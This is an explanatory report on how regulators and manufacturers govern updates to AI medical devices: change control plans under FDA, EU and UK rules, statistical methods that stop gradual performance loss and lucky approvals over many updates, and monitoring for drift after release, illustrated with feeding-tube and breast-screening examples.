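IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, recommends almost the same three parts in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". Neither the forum nor the FDA gives numbers for these criteria. The FDA's examples use letters in place of the required sensitivity and the permitted loss, so each manufacturer has to propose its own numbers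 and persuade reviewers to accept them.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and in general within its more specific indications for use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of the intensive care alarm described earlier retrains the model and finds that the alarm can now predict instability before it begins, with no loss of sensitivity. The maker cannot advertise this new ability under its plan, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. Similarly, the plan for the skin-lesion software mentioned earlier covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not thermal cameras.

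A change in the plan also needs a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the authorised method. The FDA describes software that recommends ventilator settings, whose maker planned to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. When the maker retrained it, it had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it had to make a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

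If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable but open to abuse, because a team that looked for an excuse to retest after every failure but never after a pass would eventually get a bad update through by luck.

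If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The agency could then seize the device or seek an injunction.

### A worked example

Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which can end up in a lung instead of the stomach. The software moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the FDA has authorised it for one manufacturer's X-ray machines, on which it catches about 90% of misplaced tubes and clears 85% of well-placed ones. The software's maker wants to retrain it for other manufacturers' machines. The figures here are illustrative.

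The plan allows any digital machine that meets a stated minimum resolution. Three radiologists will set the reference standard for each image. For each test, the plan also fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that a new version may show and still be accepted. If the margin for sensitivity on a new machine is five percentage points, and the maker wants an 80% chance of passing when the new machine is truly as good as the old ones, the number of misplaced tubes it needs from each type of machine is:

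n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10/0.05²

This comes to about 565. The maker retrains the model, runs the tests and gets these results:

| Test | Largest loss allowed | Result for the retrained version | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes on the new machine | 5 points | Catches 506 of 565; the authorised version caught 507 of 565 on the old machines | 3.7 points |
| Misplaced tubes on the old machines | 2 points | Catches 12 that the authorised version missed and misses 10 that it caught, out of 565 | 1.3 points |
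| Well-placed tubes on the new machine | 3 points | Clears 1,710 of 2,000; the authorised version cleared 1,700 of 2,000 on the old machines | 1.7 points |

The last column gives the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. All three figures are within their margins, so the maker can update the labelling, notify hospitals and release the new version without asking the FDA. With the same number of patients, the second test is more precise than the first because both versions read the same images.

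If the software had caught only 491 of the 565 misplaced tubes on the new machine, the update would have failed. The measured loss would have been 2.8 points, within the five-point margin, but the true loss could plausibly have been as large as 6.6 points. The maker would have had to keep selling the authorised version for the old machines only.

Now suppose the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to detect collapsed lungs as well. Even if the software detects them just as accurately, this change is outside the plan, because the FDA never reviewed the new function or how the maker tested it.

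With a plan, the maker avoids a submission but still has to do most of the testing. If one X-ray in 20 shows a misplaced tube, the maker needs about 11,300 X-rays from the new machine to find 565 that show one, and radiologists have to label all 11,300.

An update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed similar rules. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that Fibresolve's plan required the retrained version to meet the original device's statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the previous one within subgroups of patients. The subgroup requirement adds protection because a device that had comfortably beaten its original targets could otherwise get noticeably worse and still meet them.

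### Automatic and local updates

In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to state whether people or software will put each change into effect. It uses the term "continuous learning" for changes that software makes automatically. It also asks whether a change will be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for particular hospitals or patients). The new version of the feeding-tube software is a manual, global update. The update in the ventilator example is local because the maker installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits. Changes to the alarm that retrains itself every night on each hospital's own patients would be automatic and local.

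The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, which it describes as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on what the software may change, and encourages them to discuss these plans with the agency early. For local updates, IMDRF suggests that the plan may also describe how the manufacturer and the hospital will work together.

Testing is the main obstacle to updates that are both frequent and local. A hospital that takes 30 feeding-tube X-rays a day would see only one or two misplaced tubes daily. It would need more than a year to collect the 565 misplaced tubes required for a single test on its own patients, so it could not validate a nightly update this way. Labelling is also difficult, because it should describe the version each user has, including any site-specific changes.

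Tight boundaries could make automatic updates more practical. If the software may only move the alarm's cut-off between two fixed values, the maker can test the device across that whole range before release. The device would then adapt to each hospital while staying within the tested range. But it would gain much less from its data than a model whose parameters could all change.

### The plans authorised so far

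Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The earliest was from the third quarter of 2023. They call this a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

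The count does not show how many companies wanted a plan and failed to get one. The FDA probably authorised more than half of these devices before it finalised its guidance in December 2024, and some makers may have no significant changes in mind. The count also does not show how many of the 43 have used their plans.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what was reported about each plan, and found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Because of these gaps, a hospital cannot always find out how its software may change. The plans the FDA authorised may still have been complete, since public summaries can leave out confidential details. Among plans with notification arrangements, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, while 33% used a message in the software. A radiologist who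 doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss a change announced only there.

Eglovitch mentions no plan that allows continuous learning, and *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. In practice, the plans seem to have let makers replace one locked model with another.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's default rule is similar, since a significant change to a device can require a new conformity assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

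*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two problems with this exception. The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its future changes, and "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation. A maker that retrained its feeding-tube software exactly as documented might therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under device law.

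According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an amendment adopted in July 2026 delayed the relevant parts of the AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems, until August 2028. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit those requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would introduce predetermined change control plans. It would also create regulatory sandboxes, temporary arrangements in which companies and regulators could test adaptive models together under an agreed plan. By late August 2026 a committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments, but negotiations were continuing, and the revision could still change, stall or fail.

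The UK regulator, the MHRA, worked with the FDA and Health Canada on five guiding principles, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (MHRA, 2023). The MHRA's earlier roadmap for software regulation included a work package on adaptive AI named Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. Since 2024, the MHRA has also run its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, where companies work with the regulator and the health service on products that existing rules handle badly. The first group of products included a system for monitoring AI tools in hospitals and a language model that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines.

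A sandbox can help regulators learn what evidence a changing device needs, but it handles only a few products at a time. Most UK makers will benefit only if the MHRA turns the sandbox's findings into general rules. Those rules may have to cover more than retraining. According to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (October 2026), US and UK regulators are working on frameworks better suited to generative products.

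### Whether the plans allow too little or too much

Some critics find the plans too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, whose authors include an employee of the device maker Philips, argues that a plan can cover only changes the maker anticipates when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate their changes that early. It adds that makers' experience in the United States shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Plans are also poorly suited to models that learn continuously and to systems that consult outside databases such as PubMed, whose contents change without any action by the maker.

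This narrowness is useful for large changes, because a change that nobody foresaw has no agreed test, and a new review is the obvious way to settle on one. The objection is stronger for small unforeseen changes. Suppose the feeding-tube plan specifies a file format that X-ray manufacturers then replace. The software's medical task is the same, but the maker may need a new submission to amend its plan. The FDA sometimes accepts a shorter form of 510(k) for such an amendment, if established methods exist for evaluating it. IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor amendments without new authorisation.

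Other objections are that the plans permit too much. The maker collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether its own update has passed. By then it has already paid for the retraining and wants to release the result. The FDA may see only a summary, and only if the maker later files another submission. Even then, the agency has said it does not intend to re-review whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate. If reviewers approve a margin that is too lenient, several weak updates could therefore pass.

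*The Need for a System View* (Gerke and colleagues, 2020), which the FDA cites in its guidance, argues that regulators should assess the whole system in which people use a device, not the product alone. By this reasoning, a retrained alarm could pass every test on stored data and still do harm if nurses had learned to rely on how the old version behaved. The FDA asks makers whether testing on a database is enough or whether users need to try the new version, but it leaves the answer to be decided for each device.

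When another company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the law requires it to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan. This is a useful safeguard because updates that only the maker has tested cannot become the benchmark for the next product until the FDA has cleared them in a later submission.

The argument that plans are too permissive is also weaker when they are compared with the default rule. Under that rule, the maker decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to submit, and it can choose its tests after seeing how the new model behaves. A plan requires it to commit to the tests and margins first. The remaining weakness is that outsiders cannot check the results. Regulators could largely fix this by requiring makers to publish the test results for each update, which would add little work because makers have to produce them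 anyway.

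## Keeping errors from building up over many updates

Every update released under a change plan has to pass a test, but a test that is sound for one update can fail to protect patients over a long series. Small permitted losses in performance can add up, some bad updates will pass by chance, and developers who reuse the same test cases can end up fitting the model to them.

### Small losses that add up

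Suppose a device catches 90% of diseased patients, and each new version may lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the previous one. Ten updates could lower sensitivity to 80%, even though each met the criterion. Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one.

A fall of ten points is the worst case. At the usual 95% confidence level, a version that is truly a full point worse passes the test only one time in 40, but a version with a smaller loss is more likely to pass. If the test is large enough to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, a version that is half a point worse has a 29% chance. Larger tests don't prevent gradual decline. With four times as many patients, the chance of passing for the version that is half a point worse rises to 80%, because the maker can then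 be confident that the loss is under one point.

What does matter is which earlier version the maker compares the update with. Write s₀ for the sensitivity of the original version, sₖ for that of the k-th update and m for the margin. If the tests made no errors, the possible rules would guarantee:

- Compared with the previous version only: sₖ ≥ s₀ − km
- Compared with the original only: sₖ ≥ s₀ − m
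- Compared with every version approved so far: sₖ ≥ max(s₀, …, sₖ₋₁) − m

Comparing each update with the original sets a minimum level of performance, but it lets a maker lose improvements made since then. If updates had raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, a version at 79.5% could replace the one at 90%. The FDA asks for comparisons with both the previous version and the original. Together, these prevent that sudden drop but still allow sensitivity to fall to 79% in one-point steps, so only the last rule protects the improvements.

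Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated these rules with a margin of five points. A new version also had to improve on the old one in either sensitivity or specificity. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, swapping the measures each time. Each version looked like a reasonable trade, but every two consecutive versions lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, the manufacturer retrained the model as more data arrived.

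| Rule for approving updates | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the previous version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with every approved version and limit errors | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

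Comparing each update only with the previous version lowered sensitivity by seven points under steady decline, and comparing it only with the original lost much of the improvement in the second simulation. The strictest rule avoided both problems but was slow to approve better versions. When the updates were improvements, the device's average sensitivity across patients was 0.825 under this rule and 0.922 under the rule that approved everything. The final versions were almost equally good under both rules, so the difference arose because patients waited longer for better versions under the strictest rule.

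### Bad updates that pass by luck

A test with a 5% error rate approves one useless update in 20. If a maker runs 20 independent tests of useless updates, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets an error rate of 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false approval below 5%. Each test then needs about 2.2 times as many patients to detect the same improvement equally often. The maker also has to know the number of tests in advance.

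For an open-ended series, the maker can give each test a smaller share than the one before. If α is the total permitted error, the k-th test can use:

αₖ = 6α/(π²k²)

These shares never add up to more than α, no matter how many updates there are. With α at 5%, the first test has an error rate of 3% and the tenth has 0.03%. The tenth therefore needs about three times as many patients as an uncorrected test, and the hundredth needs less than five times as many. That is practical for software that runs on thousands of scans a day, but probably not for a device whose maker struggles to find 174 diseased patients for one test.

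Feng and her colleagues chose a looser target, limiting the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds of testing. Each test uses up part of this allowance, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. The maker can therefore keep testing indefinitely, but over 150 rounds the limit would permit about two bad approvals. A variant also restores some of the allowance whenever a new version proves better than the last benchmark, which speeds up approvals for makers whose updates are mostly good.

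Makers can also get a useless update approved by luck if they check the results after every few patients and stop as soon as the update passes. With ordinary significance tests, a useless update is certain to pass eventually if the maker keeps checking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each result against the claim under test, at odds that would be fair or worse for the tester if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who reaches $20 can reject the claim at the 5% level. The paper applies this method to finding groups of cases on which a single system fails, sometimes with as few as 20 observations.

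A maker can also make the mistake of releasing every update that has not been shown to do harm, instead of only those shown to be non-inferior. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that slightly exceeded the permitted loss in one of 32 subgroups, with 512 cases in each. A rule that blocked the update only if a test detected harm released it 99.7% of the time, while a rule that required evidence of non-inferiority in every subgroup released it 2.6% of the time. When data are limited, an update can easily pass the first rule but will struggle to pass the second.

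The stricter rule needs a correction for the number of candidate versions, but not for the number of subgroups, because an update has to pass in all of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data, the uncorrected procedure released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, and the corrected one did so in 3%. However, the rule is so strict that in their experiments on real images of handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old version every time because there was too little data to certify a new one.

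### Reusing the test set

These corrections assume that developers finalised each version before learning anything from the test cases. Using new cases for every update would guarantee this, but they are expensive. Testing the feeding-tube software in the previous section required 565 misplaced tubes, which meant labelling about 11,300 X-rays, so its maker would have a strong reason to reuse those X-rays.

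Suppose the maker tries 20 versions on those 565 cases, and each truly catches 90% of misplaced tubes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of them would appear to catch about 92.4%. The maker might then create 20 variants of that version and repeat the process, and the score would keep rising even though the true detection rate stayed at 90%. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

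Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of selection favours updates that bring no real improvement. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them performed the same or worse on separate data. The false improvements were mostly small. Of the apparent gains of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of those above two points.

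Sunaryono's remedy divides the labelled cases into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, rotating so that each part is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. In 12 clinical tasks using past patients' data, this cut the share of false improvements among accepted updates from 20% to zero. However, the procedure only addresses the choice of a single update. A maker that used the same cases for the next ten updates could still fit the model to them.

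Another approach is to limit what developers learn from each test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout. It compares a version's average score on the training data, t, with its average score on the hidden test data, h, and gives this answer:

- t, if the difference between h and t is at most a threshold plus some random noise
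- h plus random noise, if the difference is larger

If the model's training and test scores roughly agree, developers learn only that. If the scores differ too much, developers learn that the model has fitted its training data too closely, and the answer uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The procedure stops giving answers once the budget is gone. It also adds noise that hides the influence of any single patient, so developers cannot easily tune the model to individual test cases.

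*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) addresses the problem for algorithms that developers update after release. Diagnostics World News (2019) reported Gossmann's finding that repeated use of a test set eventually produces overfitting, and that the Thresholdout method made the reported performance much closer to the true performance. But according to *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), such methods need either very large test sets or a lot of noise.

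With their own method, developers learn only whether each update passed, but they can still use those results to choose later modifications. In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, and a developer tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases, building on those that passed. When each test had a 10% error rate, with no correction for repeated testing, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one worse model approved. By the end, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

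To prevent this, the correction has to cover every update the developer might have submitted after each possible run of passes and failures. With 15 tests there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, such possibilities. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which few good updates could pass. Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in two ways:

- Recycling: when an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. This is legitimate because the guarantee concerns the chance of making any false approval. If the approved update was good, its share is unspent, and if it was bad, the error has already happened.
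- A planned path: the developer describes in advance exactly how it would retrain the model if it ignored the test results. The closer the submitted versions stay to this path, the less correction they need, because the developer has had less opportunity to exploit the answers.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, equal division approved two updates on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the method with a planned path approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the planned path. The ranking was the same on real intensive care records, but the differences were smaller. In that test, the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

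The method has practical drawbacks. Developers who learn only that their model failed get little help in fixing it, and somebody has to keep the detailed results from them. The test set also becomes outdated, since even a perfectly protected set of X-rays from 2022 is a poor test of performance on a scanner introduced in 2026.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Makers would have less reason to reuse old cases if fresh ones were cheaper to label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where they give different answers. If they disagree on 0.5% of cases, the new version's error rate can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the old one's. A maker could establish this limit without labelling any cases by running the new version silently beside the old one. If the versions disagree more often, experts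 label a random sample of the disagreements.

In tests on text, documents and images, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. The rest needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases whether or not the versions agreed.

The saving would often be smaller in medicine, where makers need to know sensitivity as well as overall accuracy. In the feeding-tube example, only one X-ray in 20 shows a misplaced tube. If all the disagreements fell among those X-rays, a disagreement rate of 0.5% could lower sensitivity by ten percentage points. The maker would therefore have to label disagreements even though the overall error rate had barely changed.

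Balachandran also spreads one error allowance over an endless series of updates, using shares that shrink as in the formula above, and argues that this rules out bio-creep. With high probability, this method never certifies an update whose loss exceeds the tolerance. But each audit compares the new version only with the current one, so ten updates could each lose nearly a point and still be correctly certified. To prevent bio-creep, the maker would also need to compare new versions with the best earlier one.

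### When patients and equipment change

Most of these guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a population in which which of two versions was better kept changing, their strictest method ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original version would have had 0.773. Updates that had looked good on recent patients turned out worse on the next ones.

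Online learning, a branch of machine learning that studies decisions made one after another, offers methods that do not require a stable population. These methods give each available version a weight and reduce it according to that version's recent errors. Over time, their total error comes close to that of the best sequence of versions chosen with hindsight.

That guarantee is only relative to the best sequence of available versions. If a hospital replaces its scanners and every available version then misses 30% of diseased patients, the best sequence also misses 30%, and a policy that matches it still meets the guarantee. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, criticises earlier methods because the best sequence "could be arbitrarily poor".

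Her alternative lets the device abstain and pass the patient to a doctor, with a fixed penalty δ for each abstention. The method starts with several strategies for approving updates, from one that always abstains to one that approves nearly everything. After each batch of labelled patients, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λL), where L is the strategy's average loss on that batch and λ sets how fast the method reacts. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one. After ten batches with λ at 1.6, a strategy with a loss of 0.3 on each batch would have 4% of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

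Because abstaining is always possible and the loss from it is known, Feng can limit the average loss in absolute terms, to δ plus a margin. She assumes that no version's performance changes by more than a known amount between batches, and that each batch is a random sample of current patients with correct labels. The limit can be loose. In one of her illustrations, with a loss of 0.15 for each abstention, ten strategies and 50 rounds, it is 0.30, twice the loss from sending every patient to a doctor. The limit also applies only to the average, so several good months can offset a very bad one.

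The loss of a locked model for predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on intensive care records from 2009 to 2019. Retraining every three months and approving every new version did best, with an average loss of 0.075. Feng's method achieved about 0.08 and gradually moved towards approving everything. Unlike approving every version, it protects against changes that did not occur in this dataset. In a simulation where conditions shifted each time an ordinary significance test approved an update, the tests did badly, while her method learned to abstain more often.

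A hospital can use the method only if it has doctors available for the patients on whom the device abstains. Somebody also has to set δ, which means deciding how many wrong answers are as bad as one extra referral. The method can also deploy a weighted average of several versions, with changing weights, so it would be hard to say which device was used to examine a particular patient.

### What regulators and makers use

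Known practice is much simpler. The FDA's guidance on change plans relies on the two comparisons above and on limited access to reused test data. In the consultancy article *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake*, Giese (2024) likewise says the FDA understands that reusing a test set too much can implicitly turn it into training data. The maker of Fibresolve had a plan with similar rules.

The FDA has also supported research on the more elaborate methods. It funded the 2022 paper on reusing test data, and four of its six authors worked for the agency, though the paper states that it doesn't necessarily represent the FDA's official views. The evidence for recycling, BRIDGE and Feng's learned approval comes from simulations and stored data, not from devices on sale.

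### Updates that no person approves

Several of these procedures could run without anyone approving each update. Software would collect new cases, test the latest version and release it if it passed. This would be faster than review by a committee. Fixing the test and margin in advance would also prevent people from making excuses to repeat a failed test.

The labels are a more serious obstacle than the statistics. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a blood test for cancer whose reference standard is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. A maker that updated the test monthly would release about 30 versions before the first patients' labels were complete. The test can also influence its own labels, because patients who test positive get more examinations and are therefore more likely to be diagnosed.

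Balachandran's guarantee fails if the system automatically chooses cases for labelling because something already seemed to have gone wrong, for example after a user complained. A hospital would naturally want experts to review those cases, but it can do this safely only if it keeps them separate from the random sample used to judge the update.

An automatic system also needs a safe fallback when the evidence is unclear. Zhang and colleagues return to the current version, which their method treats as safe because a version cannot perform differently from itself. That is reasonable while the current version still works well, but if new scanners have made it unreliable, rejecting every update leaves patients with a bad device. Referring cases to a doctor avoids this problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) similarly lets an AI system that evaluates studies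 defer to a human expert, while limiting the system's errors as its procedure changes.

Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that no automatic policy of the kind they studied could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic procedure handle the updates in between. This arrangement suits small, frequent updates with quick and reliable labels, such as retraining software that measures blood cells. It is much less suitable for a device that chooses treatments because, as with the AI Clinician, the records do not show what would have happened if the patient had received a different treatment.

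## Watching performance after release

A locked model's performance can change even if its maker never updates it, because hospitals replace scanners, admit different patients and revise how they diagnose disease.

### Two breast-screening systems

For example, researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 breast screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019. With the maker's standard cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

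The maker used local images to set a higher cut-off, which lowered Mia's monthly recall rate to between 8% and 13%. But the rate then jumped to between 24% and 39% on four of the mammography machines, at a different date for each. The researchers found from the image files that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed about the same, so the upgrade had probably altered the images in ways that did not affect people. Using a separate cut-off for each software version lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%. The researchers used stored images, so no woman had unnecessary tests because of the fault.

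Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women. It would have recalled 10.9% of women screened on one manufacturer's newer machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model. They then ran the system at 12 screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024 without using its results in patients' care, with cut-offs chosen from images taken around 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

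The system ranked women with cancer above women without it as reliably as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the cut-off no longer suited the new images and patients. The number of women recalled roughly doubled, and a maker that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

### Kinds of drift

Drift can change the mix of inputs a device receives, P(x), or the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(y|x). Here x is the inputs, such as an image or a set of blood tests, and y is the outcome the device predicts.

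In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a glucose monitor developed on obese younger men and then used by older men who are not obese. The model may have been trained on too few such patients to perform well on them.

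In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same measurements imply a different probability of the outcome. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives sepsis as an example. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ failure. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

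The outcome can also become more or less common while patients who have it look the same as before, which is called label shift. In flu season, a cough is more likely to be caused by flu, although people with flu cough no more than they did in summer. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the proportion of the device's warnings that are correct changes, as it did for the eye-screening software in clinics with less disease.

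Real cases often mix these kinds. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift in their study to newer machines, to human readers who had become more selective, and to differences in the women screened. They expect that a new cut-off can correct moderate drift but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

### Monitoring step by step

Input checks are the cheapest form of monitoring because they don't require diagnoses. Each day, software can record the scanner model, its software version, the brightness of the images, patients' ages and the share of missing blood tests, and compare them with the data used to validate the device. In Grampian, a check on the version number stored in each image file could have raised a warning on the day of the upgrade. However, most changes in inputs do no harm, and a hospital that tested 50 measurements daily at the 5% level would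 average two or three false alarms a day even if nothing had changed.

Output checks track the device's results, such as the share of patients it flags. They are good at finding faults like the one in Grampian. If a machine screens 100 women a week and the number recalled rises from 11 to 31, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues relied on recall rates because the women's eventual diagnoses were not yet known. They found that the rates varied so much from week to week that smaller drift would be hard to see.

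However, output checks are almost useless for detecting a loss of sensitivity when disease is rare. Suppose eight women in every 1,000 have cancer and the device flags 60 in every 1,000. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, it will flag about 59.6 in every 1,000. Detecting that difference reliably from the share of women flagged alone would take data from more than two million women.

The next step is therefore to compare the device's results with confirmed outcomes, which arrive late and can be misleading early on. On stored mammograms, Google's system had a sensitivity of 91% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the screening visit, and 54% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. Many of those later cancers may have been invisible or absent at screening, so 54% does not mean that the system performed badly. But monitoring that uses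 only quick diagnoses will reveal little about cancers that both the device and the radiologists missed.

Hospitals also tend to investigate the patients a device flags and send the others home. To measure sensitivity fairly, somebody has to examine a random sample of the patients the device cleared. If one patient in ten has the disease and the device has 90% sensitivity and specificity, examining 100 cleared patients will find about one missed case.

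A control chart turns the stream of confirmed results into a decision. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score that rises when the device misses a diseased patient and falls when it catches one. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85, the score after case t is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here wₜ is ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.41, for a miss, and ln(0.85/0.90), or about −0.06, for a catch. Each value is the logarithm of the result's probability at the lower sensitivity divided by its probability at the higher one. About seven catches cancel out one miss. The score never goes below zero, so years of good results cannot offset a recent decline. The chart raises an alarm if the score crosses a limit the monitoring team set in advance.

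The team then has to find out what happened and decide what to do. It would normally start with the data feed and recent equipment changes, since these are quick to check. It can then move the cut-off, stop using the device on the affected scanners, return the work to doctors or switch the device off. The manufacturer may also retrain the model, under its change plan if it has one. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US nonprofit, advised organisations buying AI devices to decide how they would spot failures and who would have authority to withdraw a device. A hospital that has not decided this before an alarm sounds may keep using a faulty device while its radiologists, IT staff and supplier work out who is in charge.

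Even a simple correction can take a lot of data. Mia's maker set the Grampian cut-off using 16,204 screening examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer, and needed 35 more cancers from after the upgrade. In London, Kelly and colleagues reviewed the cut-offs after about two weeks and aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. At one service the system then recalled 6.7% of women, compared with the reader's 4.7%, which just met the target. At the other it recalled 10%, compared with 4.7%, so the first correction was not enough.

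### How long detection takes

Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of confirmed cases of disease it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))/(0.90 − 0.85)]²

This comes to about 252 confirmed cases, which the hospital would need nearly a year to collect at five a week. In that time, the device would miss about 13 patients it would previously have caught. The hospital would detect a larger fall in performance much sooner.

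| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Wait at five cases a week | Extra patients missed by then | People screened if 8 in 1,000 have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 252 | 50 weeks | 13 | 31,500 |
| 80% | 69 | 14 weeks | 7 | 8,600 |
| 70% | 20 | 4 weeks | 4 | 2,500 |

Any delay in confirming the diagnosis adds to these waits. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows when to start counting, which it usually doesn't. A CUSUM chart avoids that problem because monitoring is continuous. With the limit set at 3, the chart above would take about 180 cases on average, or roughly eight months, to detect the fall to 85%. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, it would give a false alarm about once every 1,800 cases, or every seven years. With the limit at 2, it would detect the fall after about 100 cases but give a false alarm about once every 500.

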